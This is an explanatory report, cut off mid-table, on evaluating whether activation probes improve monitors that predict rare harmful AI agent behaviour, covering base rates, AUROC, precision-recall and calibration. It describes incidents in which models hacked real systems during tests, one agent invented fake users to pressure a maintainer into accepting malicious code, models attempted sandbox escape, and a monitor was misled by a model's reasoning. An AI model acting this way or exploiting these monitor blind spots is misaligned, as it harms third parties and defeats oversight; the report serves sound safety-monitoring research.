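# Evaluating whether added monitoring signals improve predictions of rare adverse AI behaviour

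## Risk scores, monitoring signals and the outcomes they predict

Organisations that build or operate AI systems use automated monitors to watch for harmful behaviour. A monitor converts a record of what a system is doing, or of what a user has asked it to do, into a risk score, which is a number that should rise with the chance of a stated adverse outcome. Most monitors work from text. But a language model also does a good deal of internal computation that never appears as text, and researchers can read parts of that computation and use them as an added signal in the score. Determining whether the added signal improves predictions is a hard statistical problem because the outcomes are rare and their frequency and form keep changing.

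### From a run to an alarm

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps. In each step, it writes some reasoning, calls a tool (such as a shell command or a web request) and reads the result. A run is one execution of a task from start to finish, and it can be long. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, assessed four incidents in which its models broke into outside computer systems during security tests. Each run took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

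Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, set out the arithmetic that leads from a request to an alarm. The model splits the request into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token, at every layer of the network, as a long list of numbers, its activations. The simplest monitor in the paper takes the activations at one middle layer, multiplies them by a set of learned weights, averages over the tokens and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

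score = σ(b + (1/n) Σ w·xⱼ)

Here xⱼ is the list of activations for token j, n is the number of tokens, and σ is the logistic function, which maps its input to a score between 0 and 1. Training on labelled examples sets w and b. If the score exceeds a threshold, the operator can step in. A few harmful lines in a very long document barely change the average, so the paper also tests designs that keep the highest-scoring tokens.

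Other monitors are language models. The operator puts the record into a prompt, asks whether it shows the behaviour in question and parses the reply. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) get a graded score from such a monitor by supplying two prewritten answers, one for "high-stakes" and one for "low-stakes", and comparing the probabilities the model assigns to them.

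A score has no effect until someone attaches an action to it, and these actions vary widely. Anthropic's cyber classifiers, which look for hacking, can end a session after one flagged turn. In the auto mode of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, a classifier denies a single tool call and returns the reason, and the agent can then try something else. Anthropic's offline monitors only flag transcripts. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) distinguishes the score from the alarm policy, which consists of the score, its threshold, the action and the unit each alarm applies to. Two policies that use the same score can perform very differently.

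### What a monitor can read

The most obvious source of monitoring signals is the text of the model's inputs and outputs. A prompt is appealing for prediction because it is available before the model acts, but it mostly describes the situation. When Anthropic ran its cyber classifiers over the transcripts of three of its incidents, all of them fired within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an offensive hacking exercise. They would presumably have fired just as easily on a harmless run of the same exercise, and Anthropic leaves them out of such tests because they flag so much.

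Tool calls record what an agent did, regardless of what anyone wrote about it, but they can still look harmless. The auto-mode classifier would have denied 66% of Claude Mythos 5's actions in one incident, but only 7% of an unreleased research model's actions in another. Anthropic guesses that this was because the research model's run looked unusually similar to an ordinary exercise.

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This is the closest thing a monitor has to a plain-language plan, but it can mislead. When Anthropic's offline monitor could read the reasoning, it flagged only about 1% of the Mythos 5 actions, because it was swayed by the model's repeated claims that its surroundings were simulated. With the reasoning removed, the flag rate rose to about 50%. In the research model's incident, by contrast, the monitor would probably have missed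 the incident if the model had not noticed the harm and written about it. These are single incidents and the percentages may not apply elsewhere, but they show that giving a monitor more to read does not always improve it.

Sometimes the relevant reasoning is absent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, re-created one attack in simulation with several models. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that explicit reasoning about harm appeared in 11% to 57% of the runs in which a model went ahead with the attack, depending on the model.

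An activation probe is a small classifier, like the weighted average above, trained on the model's internal states rather than its text. It takes very little extra compute because the monitored model computes its activations anyway. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that probes use about a million times less compute than language-model monitors of similar accuracy.

Raw activations are hard to interpret because each number helps represent many things at once. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct the activations from a large set of components, using only a few at a time. These components, called features, often but not always correspond to something a person can name. A monitor can use the strengths of chosen features as input, which makes it easier to see why a score is high.

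### What a prediction claim has to state

AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs of one of its own tests, in which seven models attempted hacking challenges on two simulated networks. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' hacking filters. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented other users to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but a human maintainer refused.

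How often did the models misbehave? The answer depends on the alarm unit, the thing on which one alarm is spent. Per run it is 10 in 122, or about 8%. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, accounts for one of the ten, out of its 35 runs, which leaves nine for Mythos 5 out of 43. AISI warns that the 19 actions were not separate incidents, because they clustered into a few connected behaviours. Each of the ten runs contained at least one action and the Sol run contained two, so the busiest run can have contained at most nine. The developers of a monitor that flagged that run and nothing else could report catching up to 47% of the harmful actions, or 10% of the harmful runs, and both figures would be correct. (A monitor that scores every step also gets many chances to raise a false alarm within one run.)

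The outcome also needs to be defined carefully. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, so the record has ten positive runs if the outcome is "unsanctioned action" and none if it is "harm to a third party". McKenzie and colleagues instead built probes to detect text indicating that an interaction might lead to significant harm. A request for medical advice can count even if nothing goes wrong.

Someone also has to decide which cases count. McKenzie and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o rate each text from 1 to 10, discarded the middling ratings (4 to 7) and the low-confidence ones, then balanced each test set evenly between positive and negative cases. This gives clean labels, but the test sets lack doubtful cases and don't reflect how rare positive cases are in real traffic. AISI labelled its runs by automated scanning and expert review. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic described the incidents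 in its own transcripts as closer to operational failures, since the models appeared to take their targets for part of a simulation. After a fuller analysis, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and it now treats the behaviour as misalignment. This revision changed whether the incidents would be labelled "misaligned behaviour", but they would still be labelled "unauthorised access".

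A prediction requires producing the score before the outcome occurs, from the information available at that point, whereas detection recognises something that has already occurred. AISI detected its incident through general security monitoring, which picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of traffic, after the agent had already submitted its malicious code. The gap between prediction and detection can be wide. The timeline in AISI's technical paper, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog, covers 34.5 hours and shows the submission of the code and another user's public warning about it as separate events. The same alarm can both detect one event and predict another, as an alarm on the submission would have detected the malicious code and predicted the pressure on the maintainer that followed.

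Gao defines a claim by eight fields: the target, the information visible to a rival monitor, which cases must not cross between training and testing, the timing, the unit, the rival monitor itself, the calibration procedure and the cost. Changing any field changes the quantity under study. Gao's four test settings differ in three of these fields.

| Setting | Outcome | When the monitor reads its signal | Alarm unit |
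|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure (the data of McKenzie and colleagues) | The input is high-stakes | At the input | One input |
| LASR | The model will refuse | Before the response | One request |
| AgentDojo | The agent will carry out instructions that an attacker planted in a tool result | Before the action | One security case, sampled ten times |
| ST-WebAgentBench | The agent will fail its task | Before the action | One task template |

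Only the AgentDojo row involves predicting a harmful act. "High-stakes" describes a property the text already has, developers often want refusals, and a failed task may not hurt anyone. A good result in one row is therefore weak evidence that the others would also be good.

### Rates, ranking and calibration

The definitions and later calculations use an invented example. An operator handles 1,000,000 agent runs a month, of which 100 are harmful. The operator has a baseline text monitor and is considering adding an activation probe to it.

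| False positive rate | Harmful runs caught by the baseline | Harmful runs caught with the probe added |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 of 100 | 75 of 100 |
| 0.1% | 30 of 100 | 45 of 100 |

The base rate is the share of all cases in which the adverse outcome occurs, here 1 in 10,000. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags. At the looser threshold, the TPR is 60% for the baseline and 75% with the probe. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged cases that are harmful. The PPV can be very low even at a high TPR when harmless cases vastly outnumber harmful ones.

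Those rates apply at a particular threshold, whereas discrimination is how well the score as a whole ranks harmful cases above harmless ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting as half. Calibration is how closely stated risks match observed frequencies. If a monitor is calibrated, about 2% of the runs it assigns a 2% risk turn out harmful. Halving all of its stated risks would keep the ranking the same but make the risks too low. McKenzie and colleagues wanted to send their probe's uncertain cases to a larger model. They picked the cases closest to the median score because the probe was imperfectly calibrated, so a score of 0.5 did not reliably mark the point of greatest doubt.

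The base rate also depends on the choice of population. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts from hacking tests in which it thought a model might have had internet access, and found three incidents comprising six runs. Counting each run as one transcript, that is about 1 in 24,000. After a fourth incident came to light, it searched roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds, escalated 9.2 million of them for closer review, and found the same four incidents, now comprising seven runs, and nothing else as severe. That is about 1 in 69 million. The rate was lower because the second scan included far more activity in which such a break-in was unlikely, not because the company's models had become safer.

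### Outcomes that do not hold still

The invented operator faces the same million runs every month, but real monitoring is non-stationary, meaning that the probabilities change over time.

The base rate changes when an operator changes what agents may do. AISI responded to its incident by building finer network controls into its hacking tests, so a monitor tuned on the 122 runs would be applied to a different population of runs in the next batch. The base rate also changes when a new model arrives. In Anthropic's simulated version of the hacking scenario, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably too high, since an automated auditor was actively trying to draw out bad behaviour, but a drop that large would matter to anyone who had set a threshold based on the older model, Mythos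 5.

The form of the harm also changes, and a model's record on one form is a poor predictor of its record on another. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had almost the same results in the hacking scenario, but in scenarios about breaking out of a sandbox (the closed environment in which an agent works), Opus 5 tried to escape in 15% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none.

Replacing the model can also affect an activation probe, because the probe reads numbers from inside a particular model and a replacement has different internals. Kramár and colleagues found that, even with the model fixed, probes trained on short prompts generalised badly to long ones. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the cases developers use to build a monitor and the cases they apply it to.

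Claude Opus 5.5 produced no attacks in the AISI re-creation. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that part of the improvement comes from the model reasoning more often that it may be under evaluation. If so, the attack rate has probably fallen more in tests than in ordinary use.

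## Ranking harmful cases when they are rare

The AUROC is the usual measure of a monitor when the rate of harm changes from month to month, because it does not change with that rate. It depends only on how a score ranks the cases, so developers can compute it on a test set with any mix of harmful and harmless runs. For the same reason, they cannot use it to estimate how many alarms will be false.

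### The ROC curve and the area under it

Suppose a monitor scores eight runs. The three harmful runs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the five harmless ones score 0.8, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. An operator who starts with a high threshold and gradually lowers it gets these results:

| Threshold | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | TPR | FPR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 5 | 33% | 0% | 100% |
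| 0.8 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 5 | 33% | 20% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 5 | 67% | 20% | 67% |
| 0.4 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 5 | 100% | 40% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 | 100% | 100% | 38% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR against the FPR at every threshold, and the AUROC is the area under it. The AUROC also equals the fraction of pairs of one harmful and one harmless run in which the harmful run scores higher, counting ties as half. Here, three harmful and five harmless runs form 15 pairs. The harmful run at 0.9 outscores all five harmless runs, the one at 0.7 outscores four, and the one at 0.4 outscores three and ties with one. The AUROC is therefore 12.5/15, or 0.83. Random scores would give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

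If each harmless run occurred ten times, for a total of 50, the monitor would still flag 40% of them at a threshold of 0.4. The AUROC would also still be 0.83, because the TPR is calculated only from harmful runs and the FPR only from harmless ones. But the monitor would raise 20 false alarms at that threshold instead of two, and the PPV would drop from 60% to 13%.

In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) simulated three classifiers of different quality and tested them on sets of 10,000 cases, of which 1%, 10% or 50% were positive. Over 1,000 repetitions, each classifier's median AUROC was the same at all three percentages, so the classifiers' ranking did not change.

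AUROC can be compared between datasets with different base rates only if the harmful cases in both are alike and the harmless ones are too. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, list which measures change with the base rate and warn that the list doesn't cover other kinds of distribution shift. When Anthropic widened its scan from hacking tests to transcripts of many kinds, it added hundreds of millions of harmless cases, most of which presumably looked nothing like a break-in. A monitor would probably have a higher AUROC on the wider set without being any better at telling a harmful hacking run from a harmless one.

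AUROC can also depend on how far ahead the monitor has to predict. Bansal and Heagerty (2017), in *A tutorial on evaluating time-varying discrimination accuracy for survival models*, note that a medical model may identify patients who will die within 90 days but be much worse at identifying later deaths. They suggest computing AUROC at a series of times. Each calculation includes only the patients still alive at that time and compares those who die within, say, the next year with those who survive it. This would also suit long agent runs, where a probe reading at step 10 could be informative about step 15 but useless for step 500.

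### How many alarms are false

To get from error rates to false alarms, the operator needs the base rate, π. A share π·TPR of all runs is both harmful and flagged, and a share (1 − π)·FPR is harmless and flagged. The PPV is the first share divided by the sum of the two, which is Bayes' rule:

PPV = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

In the running example, 100 of 1,000,000 monthly runs are harmful and 999,900 are harmless. A 1% FPR therefore means 9,999 false alarms. The baseline monitor catches 60 harmful runs at that FPR, so its PPV is 60/10,059, or 0.60%. With the probe added, it catches 75, so its PPV is 75/10,074, or 0.74%. The last column of the table shows what the same monitors would achieve on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless runs.

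| Monitor | FPR | False alarms a month | PPV in use | PPV on a balanced test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1% | 9,999 | 0.60% | 98.4% |
| Probe added | 1% | 9,999 | 0.74% | 98.7% |
| Baseline | 0.1% | about 1,000 | 2.9% | 99.7% |
| Probe added | 0.1% | about 1,000 | 4.3% | 99.8% |

On the balanced set, all four rows look nearly perfect and the probe seems to add almost nothing. In use, reviewers would check 168 alarms for each harmful run found with the baseline at the looser threshold, and 23 with the probe at the tighter one. PPV can fall steeply even over a smaller range of base rates. When Baygin and colleagues held the TPR and FPR fixed and lowered the base rate from 50% to 0.1%, PPV fell from 0.889 to 0.008.

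When harm is this rare, the PPV is roughly π × TPR/FPR. Catching more harmful runs can raise it only so far, since even a monitor that caught all 100 at a 1% FPR would have a PPV of only 1%. The FPR, however, can fall by a factor of ten or a hundred. A monitor that catches 45 harmful runs would need an FPR of about 0.0045% for half of its alarms to be real. An added signal may therefore help more by clearing harmless runs that the baseline scores as suspicious than by finding new harmful ones.

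Overall accuracy is no help here. A monitor that never raised an alarm would be right about 99.99% of the runs.

Developers can still use balanced test sets if they report measures that don't depend on the proportion of positive cases. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied how to train probes for rare misalignment, using spam and dishonest answers as stand-ins. Their test sets were half positive, and they reported two such measures, the AUROC and the TPR at a 1% FPR. A reader can combine the TPR and FPR with any base rate to calculate the PPV. A PPV taken directly from the test sets would apply only where half the cases were positive.

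### Measuring the top of the ranking

The operator in the example will only use thresholds with an FPR below 1%, since even 1% brings about 10,000 alarms a month. These thresholds cover one hundredth of the width of the ROC plot. If the probe caught 15 more harmful runs in every 100 at all of them and changed nothing elsewhere, the AUROC would rise by only 0.0015. In practice, improvements are even harder to see in the AUROC when harm is extremely rare, because forecasters then need very good rankings to be of any use, and very good rankings all have an AUROC near 1. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) simulates base rates from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million, and its strong models had AUROCs between 0.996 and 1.000.

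One remedy is to report the TPR at a fixed FPR, as in the running example. This measure is easy to interpret and doesn't depend on the base rate. But it describes a single threshold, and developers who choose the FPR after seeing the results can choose the one that makes their probe look best.

The partial AUROC covers a range of thresholds instead. It is the area under the ROC curve from an FPR of 0 up to a limit m, usually rescaled so that random scores still get 0.5 and perfect ones get 1. If A is the raw area,

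scaled partial AUROC = ½ · (1 + (A − m²/2) / (m − m²/2))

For the eight runs above and a limit of 20%, A is 0.067 and the scaled value is 0.63. The full AUROC was 0.83. The partial AUROC is lower because a harmless run scored higher than two of the three harmful runs. Richardson and colleagues simulated two classifiers, one better at the top of the ranking and the other better further down. The full AUROC could not distinguish them, but the partial AUROC up to an FPR of 10% could, and it gave the same result at every base rate. A limit of 10% would still be far too high for the operator in the example, who would face 99,990 false alarms at that rate.

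A precision-recall curve depends on the base rate. It plots precision (another name for PPV) against recall (another name for TPR). Average precision summarises the curve in one number. It is the PPV at the threshold where the monitor first picks up each harmful case, averaged over the harmful cases. For the eight runs this is (100% + 67% + 60%)/3, or 0.76. With ten copies of each harmless run it is 0.43, although the ranking is the same. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example in which the AUROC is 0.934 whether positives make up 50% or 5% of cases, but average precision is 0.918 at 50% and 0.463 at 5%. Random scores get an average precision equal to the base rate, so the baseline for the operator's monitor is 0.0001, and a score of 0.05, 500 times higher, would be a strong result.

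*The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) explains that known points can be joined by straight lines on an ROC plot but not on a precision-recall plot. For example, the operator's baseline catches 30 harmful runs with 1,000 false alarms, or 60 with 9,999. Halfway between these points on the ROC plot, it would catch 45 with about 5,500 false alarms, a PPV of 0.81%. A straight line on the precision-recall plot would give a PPV of 1.75% at 45 harmful runs caught, more than twice the correct value.

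### The dispute over precision-recall measures

Many researchers hold that precision-recall measures are simply better than ROC measures when the outcome is rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier argue for this using a classifier with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 40%. On ten positive and ten negative cases, its precision is 0.6. On five positive and 15 negative cases, its precision falls to 0.33, but its TPR, FPR and accuracy are unchanged. They object mainly that people who see a low FPR on an ROC plot tend to assume that few alarms will be false, an assumption that fails when the outcome is rare. A precision-recall plot shows the share of alarms that are correct, which is what these readers want to know.

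Richardson and colleagues reply that the ROC curve hides nothing, because anyone who knows the base rate can work out the PPV at each point on it. In their simulation, the same point corresponds to a PPV of 0.87 when there are nine negatives for each positive and 0.39 when there are 99. In their view, the ROC curve describes the classifier, while the precision-recall curve describes how it performs on one particular dataset. They also tried to remove the effect of the base rate from the area under the precision-recall curve by subtracting the base rate, dividing by it and rescaling, but none of these worked because the size of the effect depends on the shape of the classifier's curve. Two monitors tested at different base rates therefore can't be compared by average precision, even roughly.

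McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, attack the claim from another side. (AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which average precision estimates.) If t is the score of a randomly chosen positive case, they show that

AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) · E[FPR(t) / P(score > t)]

where E is the average over positive cases and P(score > t) is the share of all cases scoring above t. Both formulas penalise false positives. The second divides them by the share of cases flagged, which is tiny at high thresholds, so mistakes at the top of the ranking weigh much more.

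The difference is very large at the operator's base rate. Suppose the top-ranked run is harmless and the second is harmful. Swapping them corrects one of about 100 million pairs of harmful and harmless runs, which raises AUROC by 0.00000001 and average precision by 0.005. Swapping a harmful run in place 10,001 with the harmless run just above it raises AUROC by the same amount, but if 59 other harmful runs rank higher, it raises average precision by only about 0.000000006.

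On this account, the choice between AUROC and AUPRC depends on which mistakes matter, not just on how rare the harmful cases are. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC when nobody yet knows how people will use the classifier, or when missed cases are much worse than false alarms, since users will then set a low threshold. They recommend AUPRC when false alarms are the more serious mistake and fairness between groups is not a concern. They also searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 claiming that AUPRC is generally better for rare cases. Of these, 167 cited nothing for the claim, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make it.

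Their fairness concern also applies to monitoring. They simulated two groups with positive rates of 5% and 1% and repeatedly picked the adjustment that most improved a single measure across both groups. When that measure was AUPRC, the adjustments favoured the group with more positives, and in the more realistic version of the simulation the ranking within the other group got worse. On four real datasets, the results were mixed where the groups' positive rates were similar, and the effect was clearer where the rates differed more. The rates in hacking tests and everyday use of an AI system differ far more than those of any of these groups. A developer who chose between monitors by average precision on a pooled dataset could end up with one that works well on hacking tests and badly on everything else.

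Each side has a point, but the difference between them matters little in practice for a rare-harm monitor. Missed cases may be very harmful (a later section discusses this), but a low threshold is rarely practical at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, because an FPR of 20% would mean about 200,000 false alarms a month. The top of the ranking therefore matters most, as supporters of precision-recall measures say. The TPR at a low FPR, or a partial AUROC limited to realistic FPRs, measures performance there without making the result depend on the test set's base rate. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on software that looks for early cancer in a condition of the gullet, adds that neither AUROC nor AUPRC by itself reflects the burden of false alarms. To measure that burden, the operator has to choose a threshold and calculate how many false alarms it would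 produce.

### When the two measures disagree about an improvement

The choice of measure can decide whether an added signal appears to help. *A relationship between the incremental values of area under the ROC curve* (Zhou, Zhe and colleagues, 2021) compares two models that predict ovarian failure in survivors of childhood cancer. One uses the radiation dose prescribed to the abdomen and pelvis, and the other uses a more expensive estimate of the dose that reached the ovaries. On 875 survivors, of whom 50 had ovarian failure, the ovarian-dose model had a slightly lower AUROC (0.94 against 0.96) but a much higher average precision (0.68 against 0.46). It put 37 people in the highest risk group, of whom 30 had ovarian failure, while the prescribed-dose model put 13 there, of whom six had it. With only 50 events, the AUROC difference could easily be noise, but the difference in the highest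 risk group looks substantial.

Zhou and colleagues explain such conflicts by writing both gains in the same form:

gain = ∫ w(α) · Δ(α) dα, with α running from 0 to 1

Each model has a score that a fraction α of the harmful cases fall below. Δ(α) is how much the new model raises the share of harmless cases that also fall below that score. The weight w is 1 everywhere for AUROC, but for average precision it grows with α, and more steeply as the base rate falls. A new model that does better among high scores and worse among low ones can therefore gain on one measure and lose on the other.

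Their two invented scores show how this can happen. On both, harmless cases follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Harmful cases have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5 on the first score, and a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 2 on the second. The first has the better AUROC by less than 0.01. But the second spreads harmful cases more widely, so more of them get very high scores. At a 1% FPR, the second catches about 40% of harmful cases and the first catches 29%. At a 0.1% FPR, the second catches 26% and the first 14%.

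AUROC and average precision can disagree about which model is better only if the two models' curves cross. If one model is better at every threshold, it scores higher on both measures, a result of Davis and Goadrich that *Resolving power* (2023) restates. The curves can cross only if neither model is exactly right about how the inputs determine the risk. Zhou and colleagues examined 3,200 combinations of settings in which adding a second marker to a model left it slightly wrong. When half the cases were positive, the gains in AUROC and average precision had a correlation of 0.89. At a base rate of 1%, the correlation was −0.09, and the two gains had the same sign in only about 80% of the combinations. In one combination, the second marker raised AUROC by about 0.06 and lowered average precision by 0.072. Overall, AUROC fell in 29 combinations and average precision fell in 389. When the model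 with both markers was exactly right, both gains were always positive.

These are exact values for a grid of settings the researchers chose, so the 80% isn't an estimate of how often real comparisons agree. The grid also stops at 1%, a hundred times the operator's base rate. But no real monitor is exactly right about the risk, and a probe that reads activations will often be good at different cases from a monitor that reads text, so their curves should often cross. Tyagi and Heimersheim found a mild example. They trained probes on one to ten spam emails, along with either many legitimate emails or only as many as there were spam, and tested them on text messages. Training with many legitimate emails raised the average AUROC by 0.012 and lowered the average TPR at a 1% FPR by 0.031. Differences this small may be noise. A controlled comparison described in a later section found the reverse,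 with a lower AUROC and more harmful cases caught.

The 2020 preprint *Is the new model better?* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues) advised using average precision whenever the aim is to identify a high-risk group. The published version leaves this advice out. One reason for caution is that precision-recall curves are imprecise when estimated from small samples with few positives, as *Resolving power* notes.

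### Where the base rate comes from

A developer can measure the TPR and FPR on harmful and harmless runs collected separately, in whatever numbers are convenient. Medical researchers call this a case-control study. Such a study can't supply the base rate, because the researchers chose how many cases of each kind to include. Zhou and colleagues recommend taking the rate from a study that follows a whole population, or from surveillance data, and combining it with the score distributions from the case-control study. For an AI monitor, the equivalent source for the base rate is a carefully labelled random sample of real traffic.

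If 1 in 10,000 runs is harmful, a random sample of 10,000 runs has a 37% chance of containing no harmful runs. Reviewing every flagged run and a random sample of the unflagged ones is more efficient. Suppose the operator reviews all 10,059 runs that the baseline flags at the looser threshold and finds 60 harmful ones, then reviews a random 20,000 of the remaining 989,941. Each run in the sample represents about 50 unflagged runs. The estimated total is therefore 60 if the reviewers find no harmful runs in the sample, about 110 if they find one, and about 160 if they find two. Without the sample, the operator would have only a lower bound. Anthropic's count of seven runs in 481 million transcripts is such a lower bound, because its closer review covered only the transcripts that the first stage escalated.

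A tempting shortcut is to work backwards from the share of runs flagged:

π = (share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

With the baseline's exact figures, this gives the correct base rate of 1 in 10,000. But if the true FPR were 1% and the operator believed it was 1.01%, the estimated base rate would be negative. When harm is rare, almost every flag is a false alarm, so a tiny error in the FPR can be larger than the harmful runs' contribution to the flag rate.

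Tests designed to provoke misbehaviour produce many harmful runs, so they are useful for estimating a TPR, but they don't measure the rate of harm in deployment. That rate is the sum, over all situations, of how often each arises multiplied by how often the model misbehaves in it. A provoking test measures only the second factor, and only in situations its designers picked. For example, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of Anthropic's simulated hacking runs. If a comparable situation arose once in 100,000 runs of ordinary use, it would contribute about eight harmful runs per million. If it arose once in ten million runs, it would contribute less than one harmful run per ten million. The 82% result is consistent with either frequency. AISI's rate of 10 in 122 has the same limitation, because every run was a hacking challenge.

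Rates of harmful behaviour measured in tests can be wrong even for the situations the tests cover, because an auditor pushed the model or the model suspected a test. If provoked misbehaviour is more blatant than spontaneous misbehaviour, tests will also overestimate a monitor's true positive rate.

Since the base rate will be uncertain, an operator can calculate the PPV for a range of plausible values. At the 0.1% FPR, the results are:

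| Base rate | PPV, baseline | PPV, probe added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 23% | 31% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.9% | 4.3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.30% | 0.45% |

The reviewers' workload per harmful run varies by a factor of about 70 across the table, but the probe's advantage varies much less. The probe multiplies the PPV by 1.35 in the top row and by about 1.5 in the other two, so an operator who knows the base rate only to within a factor of ten can still tell which monitor is better at this threshold.

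## Whether stated risks match observed frequencies

Two risk scores can rank people almost equally well and still lead to very different decisions. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of QRISK2 and NICE Framingham, which both estimate a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Their AUROCs on two million British patients were 0.771 and 0.776, but NICE Framingham overestimated the risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, doctors would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 using NICE Framingham and 110 using QRISK2, which was well calibrated. Measures of ranking, such as AUROC and average precision, can't detect this kind of error.

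### Level, spread and shape

The simplest check is to add up the stated risks of all cases and compare the total with the number of adverse outcomes. If the two match, the score has calibration in the large. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) applies this check to ADNEX, which estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. On 894 women, ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91, but the number of malignant tumours was 23% higher than the sum of its stated risks.

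Finer checks use logistic recalibration, which fits a line relating the stated risks to the outcomes:

logit(true risk) = α + β · logit(stated risk)

Here logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. With β fixed at 1, the fitted α is the calibration intercept. It should be 0. A negative value means the stated risks are too high overall, and a positive value means they are too low. ADNEX had an intercept of 0.81, so the true odds were about 2.2 times the stated odds, and a stated risk of 10% corresponded to a true risk of roughly 20%.

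Fitting α and β together gives the calibration slope, β, which measures the spread. It should be 1. Below 1, the stated risks are too extreme. For example, suppose a monitor for the running example has a slope of 0.5, with α at −4.6. A run with a stated risk of 0.01%, the base rate, really has that risk. But a stated 1% corresponds to 0.1%, and a stated one in a million corresponds to one in 100,000. (The α of −4.6 looks alarming, but it only keeps the line passing through the base rate. When harm is rare, the level has to come from the fit with β fixed.)

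A calibration curve plots the observed frequency against the stated risk and should follow the diagonal. It can reveal errors that the intercept and slope miss, such as risks that are too high only in the middle of the range. A precise curve needs a lot of data. The 2019 paper by Van Calster and colleagues cites a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without. To reach that minimum, the operator in the example would need two months of traffic with every harmful run identified. Nearly all the runs would also sit in one corner of a plot with ordinary axes, so logarithmic axes are more useful.

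With less data, the operator can compare a few bands of risk. The two thresholds in the running example divide the runs into three:

| Band | Harmful runs, baseline | Frequency | Harmful runs, probe added | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the 0.1% FPR threshold | 30 of 1,030 | 2.9% | 45 of 1,045 | 4.3% |
| Between the two thresholds | 30 of 9,029 | 0.33% | 30 of 9,029 | 0.33% |
| Below the 1% FPR threshold | 40 of 989,941 | 0.0040% | 25 of 989,926 | 0.0025% |

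A monitor that assigns each run the frequency of adverse behaviour observed in its band is calibrated on this traffic. Within a band, it could still overstate the risk of everyday requests and understate the risk of hacking tests, so the operator should repeat the check separately for each large group of runs.

### The Brier score and the log score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated risk and the outcome, which counts as 1 if harm occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. When harm is rare, a monitor that gives every run a risk of zero gets a very low score even though it is useless. Its error is 1 on each of the operator's 100 harmful runs and 0 on the rest, so its Brier score is 100/1,000,000, or 0.0001. A monitor that gave every run a risk of 50% would score 0.25.

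The score therefore needs a reference point. The usual one is a constant forecast of the base rate, which has a Brier score of π − π², here 0.00009999. Skill is the proportional improvement on it:

skill = 1 − (Brier score / Brier score of the constant forecast)

Raw Brier scores can't be compared across populations with different risks. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, simulated two such populations. Forecasts equal to the true risks had a median score of 0.167 in the first, while forecasts 10 percentage points too high scored 0.064 in the second. The worse forecasts got the better (lower) score because outcomes in the second population were easier to predict.

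A decomposition shows what goes into the score. Group the N runs by stated risk, so that group k has n runs, a stated risk f and an observed frequency o. Then

Brier score = Σ (n/N)(f − o)² − Σ (n/N)(o − π)² + π(1 − π)

The first term, reliability, is the penalty for miscalibration. The second, resolution, is the credit for sorting runs into groups whose frequencies differ from the base rate. The third, uncertainty, depends only on the outcomes. For the calibrated three-band baseline, reliability is 0, resolution is 0.00000097 and uncertainty is 0.00009999. Adding the probe raises resolution to 0.00000203.

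The log score (also called log loss) is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the monitor gave to what actually happened. Both scores are strictly proper, which means that only the true risks give the best expected score. They behave very differently when harm is rare:

| Forecast | Brier score | Brier skill | Log score | Log skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
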